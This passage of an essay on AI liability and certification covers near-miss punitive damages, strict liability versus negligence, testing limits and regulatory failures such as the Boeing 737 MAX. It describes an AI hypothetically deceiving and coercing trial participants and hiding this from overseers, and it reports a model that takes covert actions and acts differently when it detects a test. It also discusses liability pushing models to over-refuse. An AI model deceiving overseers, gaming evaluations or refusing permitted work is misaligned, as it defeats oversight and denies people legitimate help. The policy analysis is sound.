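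Even a strong claim may settle before a court rules on it. The best-known early suit against a chatbot company, brought by a Florida mother after her son's suicide, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so no jury in those cases decided how careful a chatbot's maker has to be. Slow courts would also be dangerous after a catastrophe. While a case is pending, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it might gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

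### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil accepts that compensatory damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts, and proposes charging companies for the risk before any catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. These damages would cover only uninsurable risk, which would be smaller for a company that could show it was able to buy more insurance.

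In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

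The $2 billion award is too small if the near miss itself was unlikely, because the developer decides whether to deploy the system before anyone knows how the trial will turn out. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance of a scandal like this one, followed by a successful lawsuit. The developer would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To make it expect to pay the full cost, the award would have to be $2 billion ÷ 0.1 = $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant. With a 1 per cent chance, it would have to be $200 billion.

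Weil's general formula can give either answer. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm at the time of deployment, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the uninsurable risk, and can be set at 1 for now. Weil first defines CT as the harm the developer's actions were *expected* to cause. A 10 per cent chance of $10 million of harm makes CT $1 million, so each participant receives $200 million and the total is the correct $20 billion. Weil later describes estimating CT by working out how much harm the system actually did. That makes CT $10 million, so each participant receives $20 million,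 as in the clinical trial example. Only the first definition achieves Weil's stated aim that companies should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

No division is necessary if the 0.2 per cent is instead the chance that the system, *once it had misbehaved*, would cause a catastrophe rather than a scandal. The chance of misbehaviour then affects the risk and the likelihood of paying for it equally, so it cancels out. A jury might well think of the question this way, but Weil wants the risk as a reasonable developer would have judged it before deployment, without knowing that something would go wrong. A judge would have to tell jurors which probability to estimate, because in this example the two differ by a factor of ten.

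The company must also be able to pay the corrected award, which equals the catastrophic harm multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe and divided by the chance of a near miss. A developer worth $1.75 trillion can pay the full award for a possible $10 trillion harm only if near misses that lead to judgments are at least 5.7 times as likely as the catastrophe. If victims could collect only $100 billion, those near misses would have to be at least 100 times as likely. Weil's remedy could therefore work for dangers that usually cause small accidents first.

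### Objections to near-miss damages

An AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be capable enough to avoid being caught in anything smaller, so some catastrophes may come without warning. Weil told Filan that the scheme does not need any near misses, as long as developers think one is likely. A system might also reveal itself because it has narrow goals or acts too early, for example in a failed attempt to take over computers. But Weil concedes that if developers can be confident that a certain kind of catastrophe will come without near misses, liability will not deter it and the law will need other tools.

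A company might also learn to prevent only the small incidents, for example by training its system out of the sort of deception that ends in a lawsuit while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. In the discussion under Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil admits this problem and relies on the last fraction in the formula, EP/EA, to address it. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. Plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely connected with the catastrophic risk therefore receive more.

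This helps less than it seems to, because the fraction compares each plaintiff with the average, so it changes how plaintiffs share the punitive damages but leaves the total at N. Dividing the award by the chance of a near miss gives better protection. If a company halves that chance without making a catastrophe any less likely, a correctly divided award doubles, and the company expects to pay as much as before. Without the division, its expected payment falls by half. Neither version imposes punitive damages on a company that prevents every small incident, as Weil acknowledges.

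Juries would have to put a number on a disaster that never happened, with experts who disagree by orders of magnitude. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, since developers respond to the award they expect. Weil also argues that a regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier, with less information, and has to know which precautions to require. The argument about averages is the weaker one, because a developer cannot pay more than it has and judges reduce awards they consider excessive. The highest estimates would therefore never be paid in full, so developers would pay too little on average even if juries were right on average.

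American law would also make such awards difficult. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. The Constitution limits their size too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be acceptable. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times compensatory damages, and in the corrected version with a 10 per cent chance, they are 2,000 times.

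Weil replies that the malice rule makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, and that state courts have the power to drop it. But Weil does not expect them to, partly because they could not easily make an exception for AI alone. That leaves the proposal to state legislatures, which could make such an exception. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might answer part of the constitutional objection.

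### Strict liability or negligence

Punitive damages address the limit on what companies can pay. Weil also wants strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a court deciding a negligence claim may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil compares this with a case in which a driver hits a pedestrian, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making. Strict liability would also reward developers for finding new safety methods, whereas negligence requires only established ones.

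On 24 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a bill on these lines for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

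- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a single training run, a threshold each state could change, and that control a model capable of such harm. If several of these companies contributed to a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. It could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to shift its liability to customers. Businesses that only use or host the models would be exempt, as would universities.

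The families in the power grid example would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless. They would still have to prove that its model caused the attack, and they could still collect only what the developer had. The bill does not provide for punitive damages or require insurance. Holding several developers liable together would add to the money available, but Weil estimates in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this would raise the largest payable harm less than tenfold. The bill would also not cover the clinical trial in Weil's example because it injured too few people, so victims of near misses would have to rely on the ordinary law.

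Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors in 2024, argues that negligence is a better fit for frontier models than strict liability, mainly because developers capture only part of the benefit of their models. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would make its model refuse to answer far more often than is good for the public. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the information was unjustified. To address this, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a developer gains or loses from a particular answer, so the developer would still have reason to refuse.

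Limiting strict liability to catastrophes may not avoid this problem. The Future of Life Institute's bill counts deaths toward its 100-death threshold over twelve months and across all of a developer's models. A medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach that threshold through honest mistakes while saving many more lives. A legislature that wanted only to deter disasters could remove the cumulative count.

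Ramakrishnan also argues that a developer can be negligent even when no precaution would have worked, because releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), ruling that a company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. OpenAI, sued over the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Suits like this one concern the deaths of individual users, where recognised precautions exist, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an entirely new kind of failure.

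The dispute matters most where the harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model with a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, or release it more profitably with a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the less harmful release, because either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the less harmful release might save the company by persuading a jury that it was careful.

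This follows from Shavell's finding that negligence works better than strict liability when a company cannot pay in full, but the advantage has a limit. Under the formula used for the table, a developer takes ideal care to avoid a negligence verdict only if it could lose at least 37 per cent of the harm, or about $3.7 trillion in a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer worth $1.75 trillion would have to spend $69.1 billion on care to avoid liability. It does better to spend $51.6 billion and accept expected damages of $10 billion, as it would under strict liability.

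Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the same limit. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose between three safety programmes. A basic one costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 per cent. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability gives the developer a significant reason to adopt either of the better programmes. With the basic one, however, its total expected cost is only $60 million, made up of $10 million for the programme and $50 million in damages. The advanced programme is therefore worth buying if it guarantees a verdict of reasonable care, but the comprehensive one, which is best for society, costs more than three times the $60 million the developer could save.

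Strict liability without punitive damages does no better when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), supports making AI companies pay for physical injuries regardless of fault, but only where the remaining risk is insurable. Catastrophes of this size are not insurable.

Both rules can also discourage developers from studying the dangers of their own models. Test results that reveal a danger may help victims prove causation, and may show that the company knew enough to deserve punitive damages. Under negligence, testing can also help a company show that it was careful. Strict liability removes that benefit, and Ramakrishnan counts this as another reason to prefer negligence. The article still concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate their models, and that independent experts should check that they do.

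## What a certifier can establish before a system is used

Ramakrishnan's proposal that independent experts check developers' safety research depends on how much an expert can learn about a system before people rely on it. A certifier decides how much risk is tolerable, collects evidence about the system, judges whether that evidence is good enough, attaches conditions to the certificate, and controls later changes. Evidence is hardest to judge when a failure would be disastrous but rare, because the system can pass every feasible test and still be too dangerous.

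### Setting a tolerable risk

Regulators often start from a risk that the public already accepts. For self-driving cars, the obvious benchmark is human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. That figure includes motorcyclists, whose death rate was about 20 times higher, so a regulator that left them out would require a safer car.

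The limit for airliners is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

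### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has passed them all, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that remains:

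p ≈ 3/n

Software that finds all 300 tumours in a set of test scans could still miss one in a hundred in use. That may be good enough, since radiologists miss more. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about a diagnostic device from a few hundred patients.

To show that a self-driving car kills people no more often than human drivers do, its maker would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

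A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car that killed half as often as human drivers do could still fail, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of finishing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles before their death rate could be estimated to within 20 per cent, instead of only shown to be below a limit. That would take the same 100 cars about 400 years, and they would kill about 96 people.

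Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. The reported rate is 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches it. But a good injury record is weak evidence about deaths if injuries and deaths have different causes. A larger fleet would also speed up testing, and 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but by then the maker would already have put all of them on public roads. Guerreiro and colleagues want a regulator to limit the size of such trial releases.

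The same formula requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, to show that a system meets the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

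Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe. If the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, that person should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. Even odds of lasting a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, increasing the amount of testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to find out is to run the program for a long time again.

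Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt then shifts to whether testers can trust the test equipment and the method of deciding which outputs are correct.

### Certifying the way software is made

Aircraft designers deal with unreliable hardware by following design rules. The most important is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so they duplicate critical parts. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure the failure rate of one computer, so they can justify the combined rate without observing a billion hours of operation.

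Redundancy works less well against design mistakes. Three copies of the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Separate teams can write different versions, but in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for another. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together on one input in 100 million. If a tenth of each version's failures come from inputs that defeat both, they fail together on one in 100,000.

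Aviation regulators examine how a company develops its software. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the DO-178C standard for this purpose. Engineers first assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

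At the higher levels, the developer writes down what the software must do, traces each requirement to the code that implements it, tests each requirement, and shows that the tests exercised all the code. Code that the tests never reach may do something that no requirement calls for. Level A requires a stricter coverage check. If a program deploys the wing spoilers only when the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttles are closed, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests.

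None of this produces a failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's drafters gave no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because they did not trust the results of the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excludes software faults. They complain that regulators ask for an extremely low probability of failure, accept that nobody can prove it, and certify the software on weaker evidence.

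Some engineers have used Littlewood and Strigini's own findings to defend this practice, arguing that regulators are right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice makes software more likely to have no faults at all, but does not support any particular failure rate. They also give a formula for how far a method's record should reassure a certifier who began with no opinion about it. If the method has worked n times out of n, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give a 90 per cent chance.

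Aviation's long record of safe flight is much stronger evidence than eight successful projects, but it applies only to new software that resembles the old. The process also cannot correct a dangerous requirement, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a regulator without enough evidence could keep the system out of service or openly accept a less demanding requirement for its first years of use. The second choice would be a political decision about acceptable risk. They prefer such a decision to claiming that the technical evidence proves more than it does.

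### Learned components in aircraft

Neural networks do not fit a process built around written requirements. Engineers train a network on examples, so much of what it does comes from the data, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Coverage therefore does not alert engineers to situations they have forgotten, as untested lines do in ordinary code.

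EASA's "learning assurance" extends the checks on development to data and training. The developer must show that its data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and must test the network on separate data. The developer must also estimate how much worse the network could perform on new inputs, and show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

The FAA has started with individual applications. The agency and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, agreed on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. They chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision and a mistake would do little harm. The FAA also wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It is concerned that the industry's draft standard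 emphasizes development too much.

That draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give both regulators a common standard. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C, so it leaves out levels A and B, which include the failures most likely to kill people.

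EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. As of September 2026, it had not yet responded to the public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Designers may be able to avoid some of these problems by adding ordinary software that checks the network's output and takes over if it is unsafe. The certifier can then examine that software using established methods. But this works only if a simple program can recognise an unsafe output. A program can easily reject a recommended altitude above the aircraft's limit. Detecting that a camera system has failed to see a pedestrian is much harder, because the program would need most of the ability the network was trained to provide.

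### Safety cases

A developer can also argue directly that its system is safe enough for a particular use, which engineers call making a safety case. The developer divides this main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

A developer's main claim for a self-driving taxi might be that it will cause fewer deaths than human drivers in one city. Supporting claims would cover how well the sensors work in rain, what the car does when a sensor fails, and how quickly a remote operator can help. This approach suits new technology because nobody has to write a complete list of requirements first. However, the developer is arguing for its own product, so the certifier has to look for dangers that the argument leaves out.

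The certifier must also consider how likely the safety case is to be wrong. Suppose its calculated failure rate is once in a billion hours, but the certifier thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an important assumption is false, in which case the system would fail once in 10,000 hours. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.0001, or one failure in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the calculated rate. More testing that relies on the same assumption would barely change this estimate, but reducing the doubt to 0.1 per cent would lower it about tenfold.

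Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that this kind of doubt was the main thing they would emphasise more if they rewrote their original paper. The doubt is reasonable even when the developer is honest. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) writes that the expensive analyses behind such claims "are so often wrong", and does not attribute the errors to ill intent.

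### Conditions and later changes

A certificate usually applies to one version of a system, for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. The conditions are especially important for a learned component, because the evidence covers only situations similar to those in its data. A regulator might approve a landing aid only for certain runways or weather, or require a pilot to confirm each decision. EASA (2026) warned Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. It also advised them to ask how an operator will detect falling performance and changes in the data after deployment.

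Changes to the system can make the original evidence out of date. Aviation regulators deal with this partly by starting with networks that do not learn in use. If a developer changes the computer that runs the network, EASA expects the developer to work out which checks to repeat.

Medical software changes more often, because manufacturers can improve it by retraining it on data from new patients. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to a device. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

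The FDA's guidance on AI devices asks for the following in a plan:

- a description of each change that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to release a version retrained for a new make of scanner only if that version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one in a fresh set of scans and raises no more false alarms. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to return to the FDA.

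The FDA has approved a method for testing each update without yet knowing the results. This works because the company can say in advance what the new version must do and can check it on a manageable number of patients. The protocol has to guard against repeated use of the same test scans, because a company that tries 20 versions and releases the one that scores best may have picked one that happened to suit those scans. The FDA also advises companies to limit their plans to a few specific changes that they can verify.

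A plan like this would be difficult to write for a new generation of a frontier model. The developer could list small changes, such as an update that makes the model refuse dangerous requests more often, and specify a test for each. But a larger model may gain abilities that nobody listed, so the developer may not know what to test for.

### What tests of frontier models can show

Frontier models do not have one intended function or a fixed set of operating conditions. Before a model's release, developers and outside testers try to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They may ask it questions about weapons, have it attack practice computer networks, or compare how well novices complete a task with and without its help. They also try to get past its safeguards.

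These tests can provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous. If a model guides novices through a hazardous laboratory procedure in a test, the developer knows it has this ability and can restrict access or add safeguards. OpenAI's June 2026 finding about biological threats is an example.

Finding nothing dangerous is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 10,000 test prompts. By the formula used for cars, it might still give a harmful answer to three prompts in every 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that would allow up to 30,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of real use, but criminals will keep trying prompts until they find one that works.

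A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, the model took covert actions in 0.4 per cent of tests, down from 13 per cent. But it sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

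Kalra and Paddock did not have to consider whether a system might behave differently when tested, because a car cannot adjust its driving in response to a road test. Testers of AI models can make their tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. These methods may reduce doubt about the results, but they do not give a certifier a failure rate.

Test results also depend on the tools testers give the model. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 per cent of a set of real software problems when shown only relevant files, and 12.5 per cent when given an interface that let it search, edit and run code. A certifier that tests a model without good tools may therefore greatly underestimate what users can do with it, and better tools may appear after release. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also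 retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test ordinary software in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Testers can still argue convincingly that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it fails much easier tasks, even with good tools and extra training. A model that cannot find a known flaw in a simple program probably cannot shut down an electricity grid. As models improve, fewer developers can rely on this argument. The rest have to argue that their safeguards would stop people misusing the model, or that the model would not cause harm on its own. Tests that find no covert actions support the last claim, but a model's awareness of testing weakens that claim the most.

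Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that progress in classifying AI risks has made it easier to adapt safety cases from nuclear energy to AI. They also warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of sight of regulators. A check just before public release would come too late to prevent harm during that time, as it would have for the three companies that Anthropic's models hacked during tests.

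A certifier can check some precautions without predicting how a model will behave. It can check how well the developer protects the weights from theft, whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, and whether staff can shut a model down quickly. Like the hotel sprinklers in Shavell's example, these can be inspected directly.

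## When the certifier gets it wrong

Direct inspection of precautions helps only if the certifier understands what it sees and is willing to report it. The Boeing 737 MAX went through one of the world's most demanding approval procedures, yet two of the planes crashed within about two years of its certification, killing 346 people.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that sensor failed,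 MCAS could force an otherwise sound aircraft into a dive.

Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe should have prevented this. But Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as potentially catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. House investigators found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result but did not report it to the agency.

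The FAA relies on such employees because they know the aircraft and the agency has too few engineers, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict among the five main factors the committee identified, along with pressure to compete with Airbus and a "culture of concealment". The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

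The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General emphasised gaps in the FAA's knowledge more than regulatory capture. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing was partly responsible for this ignorance. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser about four times as far. When the Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021, it alleged that two of the company's technical pilots had concealed the change from the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group then removed MCAS from its report on training, so US airlines' manuals did not cover it. Boeing had promoted the MAX as needing little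 extra training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

The first warning came on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018, when a faulty replacement sensor triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the aircraft landed safely. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

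| When | Who acted | What they did or found |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | FAA | Certified the MAX with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| November 2018 | FAA | Told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor, but let the fleet keep flying |
| March 2019 | FAA, after several foreign regulators | Grounded the fleet |
| September 2020 | House committee | Reported the design errors, the concealment and the conflicts of interest |
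| November 2020 | FAA | Let the MAX fly again after Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors; required simulator training |
| January 2021 | Justice Department | Charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA |
| February 2021 | Inspector General | Reported that the FAA had misunderstood MCAS |

### What the courts added

Boeing avoided a trial in 2021 by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion. About $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a fine. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. The Justice Department then decided that Boeing had broken its safety commitments, as the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, recounts in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

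Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, after a change of administration, the Justice Department offered new terms without a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists $444.5 million for the families (about $1.3 million per victim), another fine of $243.6 million, and $455 million for Boeing to spend on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he thought the deal failed "to secure the necessary accountability". Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May.

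Most families settled their civil claims. In 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash and the families who were suing gave up punitive damages, so juries have only had to decide how much compensation to award. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* covers the award to the family of a United Nations engineer. That jury was the third Illinois federal jury asked to award damages over the crash.

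In the criminal case, O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the people killed were victims of Boeing's crime, because honest disclosure to the FAA would have led to training that would have prevented the crashes. But the FAA, not a court, ordered the change to MCAS. Grounding the fleet also cost Boeing more than its criminal settlements did, and by early 2020 the company put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

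By Shavell's criteria, liability should have worked well here. Boeing understood the aircraft better than the FAA did, was worth about $200 billion, and could expect lawsuits after any crash. Liability most likely failed because Boeing underestimated the danger, like the optimistic developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. A certifier is supposed to protect the public from such mistakes, but the FAA had accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react.

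### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Better evidence about conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants have had to submit an annual environmental audit since 1996. The plants choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

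The rules already included safeguards. The state could ban dishonest auditors, each audit team could inspect at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. To test a stronger system, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a scheme with four changes:

- the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work
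- engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Audit reports under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of the ordinary plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

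The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. False reports fell even among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so honest auditors replacing dishonest ones cannot explain this. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters, so plants only slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

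Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed, but reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. They also warned that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Evaluators of AI models have a similar conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them, as some current bills would allow. A regulator could instead assign evaluators, pay them from a fund that developers pay into, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where more than 30 firms competed for the work, because there are few evaluators of frontier models and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments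 for complex audits of this kind.

Repeat tests would also be less conclusive for AI models than for water quality. A second water sample taken ten days later should give roughly the same reading, but two competent teams may disagree in good faith about what a model can do. Large gaps between their results would still be worth investigating, especially if one team's errors always favoured the developer.

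### Suing the certifier

Victims have more reason to sue a certifier when the manufacturer cannot pay. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap unauthorised gel and collapsed after an official inspection exposed the fraud in 2010. Women with the implants then sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV maintained that it could not have detected the fraud within its legal role.

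The EU Court of Justice considered the role of notified bodies in February 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. It ruled that they had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages when a notified body failed to do so. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court later that year.

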